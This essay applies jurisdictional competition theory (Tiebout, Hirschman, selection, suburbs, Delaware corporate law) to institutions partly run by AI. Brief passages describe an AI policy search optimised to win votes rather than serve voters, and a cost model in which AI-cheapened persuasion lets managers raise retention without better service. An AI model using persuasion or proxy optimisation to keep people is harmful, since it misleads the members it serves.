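# When competition between AI-governed institutions produces good governance, and when it produces capture

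## How competition between institutions is meant to work

Jurisdictional competition is rivalry between rule-making bodies for residents, companies or capital. Towns compete for families, American states compete for company registrations, and online platforms compete for users. Since the 1950s some economists have argued that this rivalry disciplines governments roughly as it disciplines shops, because people who dislike what they get for their taxes can go elsewhere. The argument covers any institution, meaning a body that makes and applies rules for its members, who are all the people living under those rules, whether or not they chose them. Researchers have recently begun to extend the argument to institutions that run partly on AI.

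Suppose two institutions have the same budget and compete for the same people. The managers of the first spend their budget on better service, such as quicker permits, fairer hearings and a clinic that answers the phone. The managers of the second spend theirs on keeping people from leaving. They pay a housing benefit that people lose if they move away, and they store school and medical records in a format that no other institution can read. Either institution could grow faster than the other.

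An institution can compete by spending its budget on serving members better or on making it harder for them to leave. The first approach wins if people can see the difference and move freely. The second relies on exit cost, which is everything a member loses by leaving, in money, ties, data, status or effort. Lock-in occurs when exit costs keep members who would be better off elsewhere. An institution can also spend its budget on persuasion, which changes what members believe about it without changing how well it serves them.

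An institution is captured when it is run for those who control it, or for a favoured group, at its members' expense. None of this is capture yet, because managers could in principle lock people in and still treat them well. But lock-in removes one of the main reasons to treat them well, which is why the two tend to come up together.

In AI-governed institutions, AI systems administer services, decide cases or write rules, and the degree to which they do so matters. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, points to algorithmic management, in which software directs, evaluates and disciplines a workforce. Such software is doing administration when it directs workers, and comes close to deciding cases when it disciplines them. A moderation bot decides a case when it removes a forum post.

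*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) describes a small example of AI writing rules to win votes. Players of an economic game voted on policies for redistributing money. Researchers trained neural networks to imitate the players' votes, then used a learning algorithm to search for a policy that would win votes. That policy won a majority among new players. The algorithm was optimising for votes, which may not be the same as serving the voters. Few AI-governed institutions compete for members yet, so the theory that follows is mostly about towns and firms.

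### Tiebout's model

The standard starting point is *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956) by the economist Charles Tiebout, which responds to a problem about public goods posed by Richard Musgrave and Paul Samuelson. Samuelson defined a public good as one that everyone enjoys in common, with one person's use taking nothing away from anyone else's. Street lighting comes close. To decide how much lighting to buy and whom to tax for it, a government needs to know how much residents value it. But residents who expect their taxes to depend on how much lighting they say they want have a reason to understate it, because they can benefit from the lighting anyway. Musgrave and Samuelson concluded that no market-type solution exists.

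Tiebout replied that Musgrave and Samuelson had tacitly assumed a central government. Much public spending was local. In fiscal year 1954, American local governments spent about $17 billion on goods and services, while the federal government spent about $15 billion outside defence. People can also choose among local governments. A city resident about to move to the suburbs compares schools, parks, police and roads, and the choice of suburb shows what that resident values. Moving or staying put thus reveals willingness to pay for public services, as buying or not buying does for goods in a shop. People end up with the local government whose mix of taxes and services suits them best, a result economists now call Tiebout sorting.

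The model rests on seven assumptions.

1. People are fully mobile and go wherever best fits their preferences, which do not change.
2. They know how communities differ in taxes and spending, and they react to the differences.
3. They have a large number of communities to choose from.
4. Jobs tie nobody to a place. Tiebout suggests imagining that everyone lives on dividends.
5. Services in one community neither help nor harm its neighbours.
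6. Every bundle of services has an optimal community size, the number of residents at which the average cost is lowest.
7. Communities below that size try to attract people, communities above it try to shed them, and communities at the optimum try to hold steady.

Tiebout explains the sixth assumption, which is the odd one, using the example of a beach. Suppose a community's tastes make 13,000 residents the best size, and that many people need 500 yards of beach. The town has 600 yards. Doubling the population would leave it 400 yards short, so some people who want to live there will need a similar town elsewhere. Without some fixed resource of this kind, nothing determines how many communities there are. Tiebout also sketches a more extreme version with infinitely many communities, in which each person can be their own municipality and the public goods problem disappears because nobody shares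 goods with anyone else.

Tiebout admits, in discussing his seventh assumption, that it is easier to imagine a community trying to grow than one trying to shrink. Developments such as Levittown wanted more residents, but "no alderman in his right political mind" would say the city was too big.

If all seven assumptions hold, people move from communities that are too large to ones that are too small, and each place fills with residents who want what it offers. Tiebout's conclusion is more modest than its reputation. He thought the outcome was the best obtainable given preferences and resources, and that local government "need not take a back seat" to real private markets, which have monopolies and frictions. He also thought city managers might be under more pressure to hold down costs than company managers are, because rival towns' costs are on the public record.

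Tiebout himself relaxed the assumptions that communities do not affect one another and that moving is free. A town gains when its neighbour sprays trees against Dutch elm disease, and suffers when its neighbour's policing is poor. To illustrate the cost of moving, he supposed that lifeguards across the country organise and win higher wages, which raises taxes in every town with a beach. Residents who never swim will stay and pay for lifeguards they do not want unless the saving from moving inland is worth the cost of the move. The higher that cost, the worse the match between public spending and residents' preferences.

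In *A Critique of Tiebout's Theory of Local Public Expenditures*, Bewley (1981) built a rigorous version of Tiebout's model in which equilibria exist and are Pareto optimal, meaning that nobody can gain without somebody else losing. But this version needs very special assumptions that make local public goods essentially private. When Bewley generalised it in several directions, he found examples with no equilibrium or with an inefficient one, and concluded that Tiebout's idea yields no satisfactory general theory.

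James Buchanan, whom economists often pair with Tiebout, disagreed with him about mobility. According to a historical study on the Mercatus Center's site, *The Distance between Buchanan's 'An Economic Theory of Clubs' and Tiebout's 'A Pure Theory of Local Public Expenditures'*, Buchanan saw people's movement as a source of inefficiency. Movement could be inefficient when households share the cost of a service. If 1,000 households share a school that costs $1 million, each pays $1,000. A household deciding whether to leave considers its own saving but not the extra dollar or so that each of the other 999 would have to pay.

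These objections limit how far one can trust the result, but people still used it. Fischel (2006) notes in *The Tiebout Model at Fifty* that Wallace Oates gave the theory empirical content. Economists have tested it on American suburbs ever since.

The first two assumptions matter most for the two rival institutions. If moving is free whatever an institution does, spending money to make it harder has no effect. If everyone knows what each community provides, propaganda has no effect either. Tiebout's city managers compete on taxes and services because they have no other way to compete in his model.

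### Exit and voice

Tiebout's residents compare places and move, but they never complain. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways members can respond when an organisation gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or they can complain, vote and organise from within, which he called voice. Exit is simple, but managers see only that numbers are falling and have to guess why. Members who use voice can explain what is wrong, but this takes effort, and those who stay quiet share in whatever it achieves.

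The option of exit can strengthen voice, because institutions give more attention to complaints from people who could leave than to those from people who cannot. It can also weaken voice, because leaving is often easier than arguing.

The most important case here is when the most demanding members leave first. A price rise drives away customers who barely wanted the product, but a fall in quality drives away those who value quality most, who would also have complained the loudest and most effectively. Hirschman's examples were the Nigerian railways, which kept performing badly while shippers switched to lorries, and state schools, where the parents keenest on education may be the first to pay for an alternative. If public money replaces the lost revenue, these departures don't hurt the managers, who are left with fewer critics.

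So a little competition can be worse than none. Critics stay in an institution that has no rivals, and strong rivals force it to satisfy them. But if the rivals attract only the critics, the remaining members complain less and the managers face fewer constraints, which can lead fairly directly to capture. Hirschman also noticed that exit achieves little when every rival has the same fault, because dissatisfied customers move from one firm to another, and each firm gains roughly as many as it loses and learns nothing from their leaving.

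Theory alone does not settle how much of this happens in practice. Beard, Macher and Mayo, in *Market Structure, Quality and Consumer Behavior*, show that the relationship between complaints and the number of competitors is ambiguous in principle. They looked at complaints about American local telephone service and found considerable support for Hirschman's conjecture. But telephone customers have less to argue about than citizens do, and much less to lose by switching.

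### What selection needs, and what it favours

Tiebout and Hirschman both explain competition through the choices people make. One can also ask which kinds of institution become more common. Selection pressure is the tendency of some kinds to survive, grow or be copied more than others, and it requires surprisingly little.

The biologist Richard Lewontin set out the conditions for natural selection in *The Units of Selection* (1970). Individuals must differ, the differences must affect survival and reproduction, and offspring must resemble their parents in this respect. Lewontin notes that inheritance can be cultural rather than genetic, and that populations can take the place of individuals. Selection also doesn't require competition for scarce resources. Two bacterial strains with more nutrients than they need undergo selection if one divides faster.

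Natural selection among institutions requires variation in their rules, differences in their survival or growth, and copying. Copying is the part that least resembles its biological counterpart. Harré compares an organisation's routines to genes, except that routines also pass between existing organisations. When a routine is software, it can be copied almost exactly, which would make selection faster among AI-governed institutions than among towns.

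None of these conditions refers to the welfare of members. The economist Armen Alchian made a similar point about firms in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). He argued that firms that make a profit survive, whatever their motives or reasoning, and that they need only do better than their actual rivals, "even if all the competitors loaf". Tiebout took his distinction between governments that "adapt to" residents and governments that the system "adopts" from this essay.

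Survival also depends partly on luck. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel in which two million Parisians pair off to match coins, one toss a second for eight hours a day. Each pair plays until the winner of the first toss is back to even. After ten years, about a hundred pairs will still be playing. Long survival is therefore weak evidence of merit unless one knows how many competitors started.

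Harré uses a formula from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, that puts the opening question rather exactly:

w̄ · Δπ̄ = Cov(w_g, π_g) + E[Cov(w_i, π_i)]

Here π is performance, taken to mean how well an institution serves its members, and w is fitness, meaning how much it grows. The bars mark averages. The first term on the right is the covariance between growth and service across institutions, and the second covers selection within each institution. If institutions that serve their members well also grow more, the first term is positive and average service improves, but the term can be negative if the institutions that grow are the ones that hold on to people.

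Some invented numbers for the two rivals show how. They start at equal size, the first with a service score of 8 and the second with 4. Each takes in newcomers equal to half its membership. The same number of people leave the first for ordinary reasons, such as a job elsewhere, but leaving the second is so difficult that nobody does. The first therefore stays the same size (w = 1) and the second grows by half (w = 1.5). The covariance is −0.5 and average growth is 1.25, so average service falls by 0.4, from 6 to 5.6. It falls because a larger share of people now live in the second institution, even though service at neither institution got worse.

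The second term, competition inside an institution, matters for capture. Departments, officials and AI systems compete for budget and influence, and whatever wins may damage the institution as a whole. Lewontin describes a similar case in the fungus *Aspergillus*, where a mutant particle displaces the normal one inside mixed cells but is kept in check because cells that contain only the mutant die. A faction that runs an institution for its own benefit faces a similar check only if badly run institutions shrink or fail, and lock-in is a way to keep them from doing so.

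### A small cost model

What would make the managers of an institution choose service over the alternatives? The following arithmetic is an illustration made for this text, and its numbers come from no study. Write a member's reason to stay as

R = s + d·p + k

where s is service, p is persuasion, k is exit cost, and d is the share of persuasion that members fail to discount. If d is 1, members believe everything. If it is 0, they believe nothing.

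Managers pay c_s for each point of service, c_p for each point of persuasion and c_k for each point of exit cost. Since only a share d of the persuasion has any effect, each effective point costs c_p/d. Managers who care only about keeping members buy service, persuasion or exit cost, depending on which of c_s, c_p/d and c_k is lowest.

| Situation | Service (c_s) | Persuasion (c_p/d) | Exit cost (c_k) | Cheapest |
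|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point: c_p = 2, d = 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Service |
| AI cuts c_p to 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 3 | Persuasion |
| AI advisers then cut d to 0.2 | 1 | 2.5 | 3 | Service |
| d stays at 1, AI cuts c_s to 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 3 | Service |

Suppose the managers have a budget of 12, which at first they spend on 12 points of service. Once AI makes persuasion cheap, they spend the same money on 24 points of persuasion instead. Members then feel twice as attached to an institution that spends nothing on serving them. From the outside this would look like success, because retention is up and reported satisfaction presumably is too.

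The third row adds AI systems that check claims and compare institutions for members. These systems don't have to be perfect, because with c_p at 0.5 and c_s at 1, service becomes the more cost-effective choice as soon as d falls below one half. In the last row, members are as gullible as before, but service is still more cost-effective because AI has lowered its cost further. Cutting all three costs in the same proportion would not change the outcome, which depends on relative costs and therefore on where AI is most useful first.

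In these terms Tiebout's model is the special case in which managers cannot create exit costs at any price and d is zero.

The arithmetic leaves out a lot. It assumes that costs are linear, so managers put the whole budget into one thing. Real costs rise as the easy gains run out, so managers would divide the budget among all three until the next effective point cost the same in each. The arithmetic also treats persuasion as worthless to members, but some persuasion tells people true things they did not know, which brings them closer to Tiebout's second assumption.

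The most serious gap is probably in k, because lock-in keeps members but does not attract them. A newcomer weighs only s + d·p, and one who foresees the lock-in will count k as a reason not to join. An institution that relies on lock-in therefore needs members who were born into it, did not look ahead, or joined when the service was good. It can get around this problem by serving people well until they have settled in and less well afterwards, a familiar pattern in the economics of switching costs.

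### Communities that run their own AI

Leibo and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, have applied Tiebout's model directly to AI. They imagine one provider supplying a general model with basic safeguards, which many communities and app developers copy and adapt. A web forum might tune a moderation bot to its own rules and history. Others could then copy the forum's version, so the scheme has variation and copying built in.

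Within its community, such a bot is a public good, because every member can use it without using it up. It also has the usual free-rider problem. The bot learns what is acceptable from members who bother to approve or disapprove, and each member would rather leave that work to the others. Tiebout's answer fits here because people can pick a community whose norms they like and which requires no more work than they are willing to do. Leibo and colleagues suggest that overall welfare may then be higher than in a world of generic AI systems that belong to no community. They also think that competition for users would push developers to improve quality and cover more niches.

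Sorting of this kind gives members what they want, but it can harm everyone else. Their own example is an extremist network that instructs its chatbot to deny the Holocaust. This violates the fifth assumption, about spillovers, and free movement can't fix that.

They doubt the first assumption, though. If communities are social networks with thick connections between members, people may find it too hard to move, and Tiebout's model requires mobility. There is already some sign of this on social media, where many users have left the large platforms for smaller ones with more congenial norms, but many others stay among people they disagree with because their audience and income are there. Such ties create an exit cost without any spending by a manager. In the cost model, this means k starts well above zero, and it is likely to be higher the longer a community has existed and the more its members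 like one another.

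## American suburbs and residents who move

American suburbs are a good place to test Tiebout's idea. A large metropolitan area may contain dozens of towns and school districts within reach of the same jobs, so a household can change its local government without changing much else. People run all of these governments, so the evidence applies to AI-governed institutions only by analogy.

The literature often conflates the claim that Tiebout sorting happens, so that neighbours tend to have similar tastes and incomes, with the claim that this sorting makes governments give better value for money. Sorting can happen without making governments more efficient. If every town wasted a tenth of its budget, families who cared about schools would still gather in the towns that spent the most on them.

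### House prices in New Jersey

Tiebout's article attracted little interest for thirteen years. Fischel dates its success from when Wallace Oates connected it to house prices. If people shop for towns, they should pay more for a house in a town that offers better services for its taxes. Oates (1969), in *The Effects of Property Taxes and Local Public Spending on Property Values*, tested this on 53 residential towns in northeastern New Jersey, each with between 10,000 and 50,000 people. He related the median value of owner-occupied houses in 1960 to each town's property tax rate and school spending per pupil, allowing for distance from midtown Manhattan, the size and age of the houses, and residents' incomes.

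House prices could also affect tax rates and school spending, because expensive houses let a town fund good schools at a low tax rate. Oates therefore preferred estimates from two-stage least squares, a method that replaces the actual tax rate and school spending with values predicted from other factors.

On those estimates, raising the tax rate from 2 to 3 per cent without improving any service lowers the price of a $20,000 house by about $1,500. If buyers had allowed for all of the extra tax, including the way the bill shrinks as the house loses value, the fall would have been about $2,260. So the price reflected about two-thirds of the extra tax, an effect economists call capitalization. Raising school spending from $350 to $450 per pupil added about $1,200. If a town raised its taxes and spent the money on its schools, house prices would stay roughly the same. Oates warned that these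 figures indicated only orders of magnitude.

Buyers in New Jersey evidently knew something about taxes and schools and would pay more for a town with better ones, but that is little evidence that the towns were well run. Matthew Edel and Elliott Sclar objected in 1974 that if new towns and houses could be built wherever people wanted them, nobody would have to pay extra to live in a good town, and prices would not vary with taxes and services. On their reading, Oates had measured a shortage of good towns. According to the economists Baicker, Clemens and Singhal, later estimates of how much taxes and services affect house prices vary widely, and the evidence for Tiebout's main predictions is mixed.

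### Pollution and movement in California

Prices can adjust without anybody moving. In *Do People Vote with Their Feet?*, Banzhaf and Walsh (2008) studied whether people move in response to air pollution in California. Since 1987, plants that handle large amounts of certain hazardous chemicals have had to report their emissions, and the figures became public in 1989. Banzhaf and Walsh divided the state's urban areas into a grid of 25,166 circles, each half a mile across, because census tracts vary enormously in size and their boundaries change. They then compared population growth between 1990 and 2000 in circles near a reporting plant with growth in similar circles elsewhere.

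| Circle's exposure | Population effect, circles counted equally | Population effect, circles weighted by population |
|---|---|---|
| Plant nearby in 1990 | −10 to −12% | −4 to −5% |
| Plant arrived during the decade | −7 to −9% | −1 to −2%, not significant |
| Plant left during the decade | +5 to +6% | about +3% |

These regressions include full controls. The right-hand column better represents the typical resident, and its effects are much smaller because large percentage changes are easier in places with few people. Average household income in circles with a plant in 1990 also grew by $2,000 to $3,000 less over the decade than income elsewhere, although weighting by population makes some of the income results statistically insignificant.

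Because richer households will pay more for clean air, the model behind the study predicts that households will sort by income. This sorting means that when a place just overtakes its neighbour in air quality, its population can fall, since the richer people who move in each take up more housing. Population is therefore an imperfect guide to which place is better to live in.

Earlier studies of hazardous waste sites had found little movement of this kind, which Banzhaf and Walsh attribute partly to the use of large census tracts. Their own evidence that people move is fairly strong. But some of their most careful comparisons are between circles in the same school district, which removes many of the differences between governments. Their study shows that households reacted to pollution, but it doesn't test whether any government reacted to losing households.

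There is also some evidence that people sort by taste. Edward Gramlich and Daniel Rubinfeld reported in 1982, from a survey in Michigan, that neighbours' wishes for public spending were more alike in large metropolitan areas, where people had more towns to choose from. Few people move because of a bad pavement, but as Fischel points out, someone who is moving anyway can ask about local services with little effort. Americans now move less often than they used to, so they have fewer occasions to ask.

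### School districts and streams

Schools are the main item in American local budgets, and economists have studied them for signs that governments respond to competition. The best-known study, *Does Competition among Public Schools Benefit Students and Taxpayers?* (Hoxby 2000), compares metropolitan areas with many school districts to areas with few. It measures choice among districts as one minus the sum of the districts' squared shares of enrolment. An area with one district scores 0, an area with four equal districts scores 0.75, and an area with many small ones scores close to 1.

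Simply comparing areas with many and few districts might mislead, because the number of districts may depend on how good the schools are. If neighbouring districts tend to merge with a well-run one, for example, areas with good schools will have fewer districts. Hoxby needed something that had affected the number of districts but had no other influence on schools today, and chose streams. Streams once made travel difficult, so areas with many of them should have formed more and smaller districts. Hoxby counted the larger and smaller streams in each area, used the counts to predict how much choice among districts the area had, and related the predicted choice to test scores and spending.

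Hoxby found that areas with more choice had higher scores, and that moving from 0 to 1 on the index cut spending per pupil by about 7 per cent. The 1994 working-paper version also found lower teacher salaries and larger classes in these areas. The efficiency claim predicts this combination of better results and fewer resources. Hoxby also found that little of the effect came from households sorting themselves.

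In a 2005 paper subtitled *A Comment on Hoxby (2000)*, Jesse Rothstein tried to reproduce Hoxby's test-score results and could not. He used a corrected data set that Hoxby had released to replace the original, but it still placed several Ohio school districts in the Raleigh-Durham area of North Carolina. The accompanying program also matched some students to schools at random, so each run gave a different estimate. Across 10,000 runs, the estimated effect of choice on twelfth-grade scores averaged 5.39 and ranged from 2.17 to 8.15.

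The count of larger streams mattered most. Hoxby made the count by hand from printed maps and found 5 in Fort Lauderdale, much of which is swamp or drained swamp. Rothstein counted 12 from the same kind of map, and a research assistant working separately counted 15. Without Hoxby's count, the estimated effect of choice fell by 45 to 85 per cent and lost statistical significance. Reproducible definitions, such as treating a stream as large if it crosses a county line, gave similarly small estimates.

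Rothstein also added private-school students. Where public schools offer little choice, some able students may attend private schools instead, so leaving them out could make areas with more choice look better by comparison. In Rothstein's preferred version, one standard deviation more choice raised scores by just under 0.05 standard deviations, with a standard error larger than the estimate. By comparison, a Tennessee experiment that cut classes from 22 students to 15 raised scores by 0.22 standard deviations.

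The *American Economic Review* published the comment in 2007 with a reply in which Hoxby rejected all its main points. To include private schools, Rothstein had located every student by zip code. Hoxby argued that the estimate shrank because of errors in this matching, not because private-school students were added. Rothstein's figures give this some support, because much of the drop came with the new matching, before he added those students. But the problem with the stream count appears when the sample includes only public-school students, so this part of the reply doesn't settle it.

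The dispute left the efficiency claim unproven but did not refute it. Rothstein thought that a few hundred metropolitan areas were too few to measure the effect precisely, and that the data were consistent with either no effect or a large benefit. The spending result is similarly uncertain. The corrected data show about the same saving as Hoxby published, but with a standard error four times as large.

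### Land that cannot leave

There are theoretical reasons to expect a weak effect. Bewley's examples show that competition among communities is efficient only under special conditions, and *The Theory of Local Public Goods Twenty-Five Years After Tiebout* (Stiglitz 1982) also finds that efficiency requires fairly restrictive assumptions. The objection most relevant to capture concerns land.

Residents who leave a town can't take its land with them. Dennis Epple and Allan Zelenitz argued in *The Implications of Competition among Jurisdictions* (1981) that governments can therefore keep some of the value of land for themselves, even when many of them compete. The economist David Friedman described how in a comment added to Bryan Caplan's post *Absurdities of the Tiebout Model*. Suppose a town's rulers raise taxes and pocket the money. Some residents leave, and land prices fall until cheap land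 makes up for the high taxes. Then people stop leaving, and the rulers keep collecting the taxes. Clever rulers will also provide good services, because these raise the value of the land and therefore the amount the rulers can take.

Caplan (2001), in *Standing Tiebout on His Head*, applied this to homeowners and assumed that moving costs nothing at all. Take a house worth $300,000 in a town whose government starts to waste $1,000 of each household's taxes every year, permanently. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the waste has a present value of

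$1,000 / 0.05 = $20,000.

Buyers who know about the waste will pay only $280,000. An owner who sells therefore loses $20,000 now, which is equivalent to staying and losing $1,000 a year forever. The discount compensates the buyer for the waste, so the buyer has no reason to avoid the town. The house stays occupied, and the government keeps its revenue.

This differs from lock-in as defined earlier. The exit cost is zero, because the owner has lost the $20,000 whether they move or stay. If rents fall along with prices, tenants lose less and their landlords bear the loss.

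Caplan's result depends on how fully and how quickly house prices fall to reflect the waste. If they reflect two-thirds of it, as Oates estimated, the house would sell for about $286,700, and an owner who left would avoid a third of the loss, which the buyer would bear instead. Ilya Somin, a law professor who favours what he calls foot voting, writes on Reason's Volokh Conspiracy blog that capitalization happens much more slowly than critics fear. If he is right, people still gain by moving to a better-run town before house prices there rise. Powell (2004), in *Competition and Monopoly Power in Local Government*, broadens Caplan's argument by showing that most taxes on property owners, not only property taxes, let a government extract something from them.

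### Owners as voters

Caplan considers elections the only real check on a local government, and a poor one. Fischel agrees that house prices fall to reflect bad policy but draws a more hopeful conclusion. *Municipal Corporations, Homeowners, and the Benefit View of the Property Tax* (Fischel 2000) compares homeowners to a company's stockholders, except that homeowners cannot spread their risk and so watch the management more closely. Someone who put down $60,000 on the $300,000 house loses a third of that stake when the price falls by $20,000. The price also falls at once for waste expected twenty years from now, so even an owner who plans to sell next year has a reason to fight it. Capitalization therefore makes leaving a weaker check on government (Hirschman's "exit") but gives owners more reason to press for change ("voice").

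Fischel's argument also helps explain why childless households go on paying for other people's children to attend school, a fact that Caplan holds against Tiebout. If people could escape every tax that brought them no benefit, these households would gather in towns with no schools and tiny tax bills. Fischel thinks childless owners have a reason to want efficiently funded schools because schools affect the value of their houses. Oates's estimates fit this, because the $1,200 that better-funded schools added to a house's value went to its owner, with or without children.

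Much then depends on how well local elections work. In *Tiebout Was Wrong… but Why?*, Caplan replies that a single vote almost never decides anything, even in a small electorate, so voters have little reason to inform themselves. He adds that local leaders' pay has almost nothing to do with their performance. As a rough estimate, if an owner would gain $20,000 from stopping the waste and values the evenings spent fighting it at $200, the effort is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by at least one percentage point. One vote among several thousand raises it far less, but a few persistent people at a small suburb's council meetings might well raise it that much. Fischel's vigilant owners are therefore more believable there than in a big city.

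Voters also have to notice that their government is doing badly, and comparing it with neighbouring governments can help them do so even if nobody moves. A tax rise may be due to waste or to a recession. If the state next door had the same recession and left its taxes alone, waste is the more likely explanation. In *Incumbent Behavior* (1995), Timothy Besley and Anne Case called this yardstick competition and tested it with data on American states from 1960 to 1988. Governors who raised taxes were more likely to lose office, but less so if neighbouring states had raised theirs too. Governors also tended to follow their neighbours' tax changes, but only when they could stand for re-election.

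The contrast with governors who could not stand again suggests that voters' comparison of taxes mattered, because a governor who matched the neighbours' taxes only to keep companies from leaving would have the same reason to do so in a final term. But taxes are easier to compare than much else, so a governor can keep them in line with the neighbours' by neglecting services that voters don't check. The comparison also fails when all the neighbours are wasteful in the same way.

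### Choosing who may enter

Homeowners who watch the value of their houses do not always want what is good for other people. For example, they may support exclusionary zoning, which uses land-use rules to keep out households that cannot afford a certain kind of home. A town can require large plots, ban flats or limit the height of buildings. Households in Tiebout's model choose which town to live in, but zoning also gives existing residents some control over who can move in.

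Towns have a respectable reason to set minimum plot sizes. In a town with a 2 per cent property tax, the owner of a $500,000 house pays $10,000 a year and the owner of a $150,000 flat pays $3,000, although their children attend the same schools. Poorer households therefore gain by moving to a rich town and buying very little housing. The economists Calabrese, Epple and Romano found that this free-riding often makes a system of many towns funded by property taxes less efficient than a centralised one. A minimum plot size stops the free-riding and brings each household's tax closer to the cost of its services. The tax then works as a fee, which Fischel calls benign.

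The same rules shut out people who might gain a lot from moving. In *The Homevoter Hypothesis*, Fischel reports that homeowners discourage zoning for higher densities when it threatens the value of their homes, and he blames suburban sprawl on local zoning rather than the land market. According to research Caplan cites, regulation has pushed American housing prices to roughly double the physical cost of production. This could not happen in Tiebout's model, because a town that restricted building would lose its buyers to other towns and could not raise its prices. Caplan argues that it happens because suburbs compete less than their number suggests. Most people have strong ties to a region, and the San Francisco Bay Area and New York have attractions that no rival can easily copy.

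A suburb run by its homeowners may not be competing for members in the ordinary sense. The owners gain little from having more residents, but they become wealthier when residents are richer or houses are scarcer. Somin argues in *Zoning Locks People In. We Should Free Them* (2018) that zoning must be constrained before people can vote with their feet. He was answering Richard Reeves, who had called foot voters "close cousins" of Fischel's homeowners. Reeves withdrew the remark in Cato Unbound's *A Solid Wall of Upper Middle Class Resistance* (2018) and called the two groups rivals.

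Exclusionary zoning also makes house prices a poor measure of good government. Oates found that buyers paid more where schools had more money, but buyers also pay more where a town has blocked new building. The legal scholars Rick Hills and Shitong Qiao have proposed rewarding local officials when land in their area gains value relative to land elsewhere. Somin objects in Reason that high prices often reflect exclusionary zoning rather than good policy. Under such a scheme, an official could earn the reward by rejecting applications for new flats.

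## Delaware, Texas and companies that pick their own law

Unlike a family that must move to live under another town's rules, an American company can adopt another state's corporate law by filing some papers, without moving an office or a worker. The new state's law then governs disputes between the company's directors and shareholders, wherever it does business. The Yale law professor Roberta Romano treats the franchise tax companies pay their chosen state as the price of its law.

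Delaware depends on this trade. Taxes and fees from companies registered there made up 26.6 per cent of its net revenue in the fiscal year that ended in June 2026, according to Justin Fox's Newsday column *Texas going blue portends big changes in corporate power* (2026). People, not AI systems, write and apply all of this law. The case is useful here because companies can leave with almost no difficulty, whereas the difficulty of leaving complicates most of the other cases.

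Most shareholders do not choose their company's law the way Tiebout's residents choose a town. The board proposes a move, and the shareholders can only accept or reject it. A controlling shareholder, one with enough votes to dominate the company, may decide alone. Everyone else is bound by the result, as residents of a new city are bound by laws written to attract investors.

If a new law is bad for small shareholders, the share price falls as soon as investors learn of it. The shareholders can sell in seconds, but they still take the loss, as Caplan's homeowners do.

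### A race to the bottom or to the top

In 1974 the law professor William Cary argued that Delaware's need for fees had led it to favour managers. Managers decide where to incorporate, so states compete by asking little of them. Cary thought the courts had become too lax about the fiduciary duties of care and loyalty that directors owe to shareholders. According to the SMU Corporate Governance Initiative's *Corporate Law History*, he thought the problem would not correct itself because no single state had an incentive to raise its standards when companies would then register elsewhere. He wanted Congress to set a national minimum.

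Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that Cary had the economics backwards. If Delaware let managers enrich themselves at shareholders' expense, investors would pay less for shares in Delaware companies. Those companies would pay more to raise money and fall behind competitors, and their cheap shares would attract takeover bids. Managers who want to keep their jobs should therefore pick law that investors like, and states should compete to supply it.

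Romano also defends competition, and in 1985 gave a reason to trust Delaware in particular. Its dependence on fees "precommits the state to not welching on its corporate customers", because Delaware would lose revenue if it changed its law against their interests. But if those customers are the managers, Cary could accept this as a description of the problem.

Both arguments can be right at different points in a company's life. Suppose a company will earn $10 million a year indefinitely, which makes it worth $200 million at a discount rate of 5 per cent. Under lax law, its founder could divert $1 million a year but would gain only $600,000 of it, because concealment and bad business decisions would waste the rest. The shares would then be worth $180 million in total, and the diversions would be worth $12 million to the founder.

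| | Strict law | Lax law |
|---|---|---|
| Founder about to sell 60% of the shares | $120m from the sale + $80m in shares = $200m | $108m from the sale + $72m in shares + $12m diverted = $192m |
| Founder who sold 60% years ago | $80m in shares | $72m in shares + $12m diverted = $84m |

In Winter's argument, a founder who is about to sell shares loses $8 million by choosing lax law, because buyers anticipate the harm and pay less. In Cary's, a founder who has already sold shares but kept control gains $4 million by moving to a lax state, while the outside shareholders lose $12 million. Investors who foresaw the later move would have paid less for their shares, so an honest founder would benefit from being able to make a binding promise to stay.

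*What Europe can learn from the law economics of Delaware SB 21* (2026) distinguishes between controllers who use their power to pursue a long-term vision despite stock market pressure and controllers who move value out of the company. Law that protects controllers helps both kinds.

### What share values can show

Economists have mostly tested the two views by asking whether investors value Delaware companies more highly. In *Does Delaware Law Improve Firm Value?*, Daines (2001) measured value using Tobin's Q, which is roughly a company's market value divided by the cost of replacing its assets. Delaware companies were worth significantly more than similar companies elsewhere, by as much as 5 per cent in an early version of the study. They were also more likely to receive takeover bids, and in Winter's account the threat of a takeover keeps managers acting in shareholders' interests.

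Subramanian (2004), in *The Disappearing Delaware Effect*, extended the method to later years and found the Delaware premium only among small companies, and only from 1991 to 1996. Larger companies, which made up 98 per cent of the sample by size, had no premium in any year from 1991 to 2002. In a 2002 draft, Subramanian suggested that Delaware's law on resisting takeovers might have become much like other states', or that managers paid in shares needed less legal discipline.

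Later work has not revived the claim that incorporating in Delaware raises a company's value. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Does Delaware Incorporation Affect Firm Value?* (2015) reports that incorporating outside the home state, whether in Delaware or elsewhere, is associated with a higher cost of raising equity, though local favouritism may explain part of this. Rhee (2023) examined Fortune 500 companies from 2015 to 2019 and found no Delaware premium that an investor could act on. Rhee argues that if changing states reliably raised a company's value, bankers and activist shareholders would have exploited it long ago.

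Nevada should be a good place to look for the damage Cary predicted, because in 2001 it adopted a controversial law that shields directors and officers from liability. *Can Lax Corporate Law Increase Shareholder Value* (Eldar 2017) found no convincing evidence that incorporating there lowers share prices, and cited a study in which Nevada companies had a higher Tobin's Q than Delaware ones. These findings don't show that lax law is good for shareholders, since companies that choose Nevada may differ from the rest in other ways, but they are some evidence against the view that it does great harm.

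None of these comparisons can show whether competition has made the law worse everywhere, because a fault shared by every state cancels out when one state's companies are compared with another's. Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell therefore looked at what attracts companies, and found that states with more anti-takeover statutes do better in the market for incorporations. These statutes help managers fend off buyers whom shareholders might welcome. If states gain companies by making takeovers harder, they weaken the discipline that Winter relied on.

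The law professors Marcel Kahan and Ehud Kamar argued in 2002 that states other than Delaware hardly competed for incorporations, although both sides had assumed they did. Most states stood to earn little from incorporations and made no serious effort to win them. Most companies that weren't incorporated in Delaware had stayed incorporated in the state where they had their headquarters. On this view, Delaware was closer to a monopolist than to one of Tiebout's many towns, and could sometimes protect shareholders without losing business.

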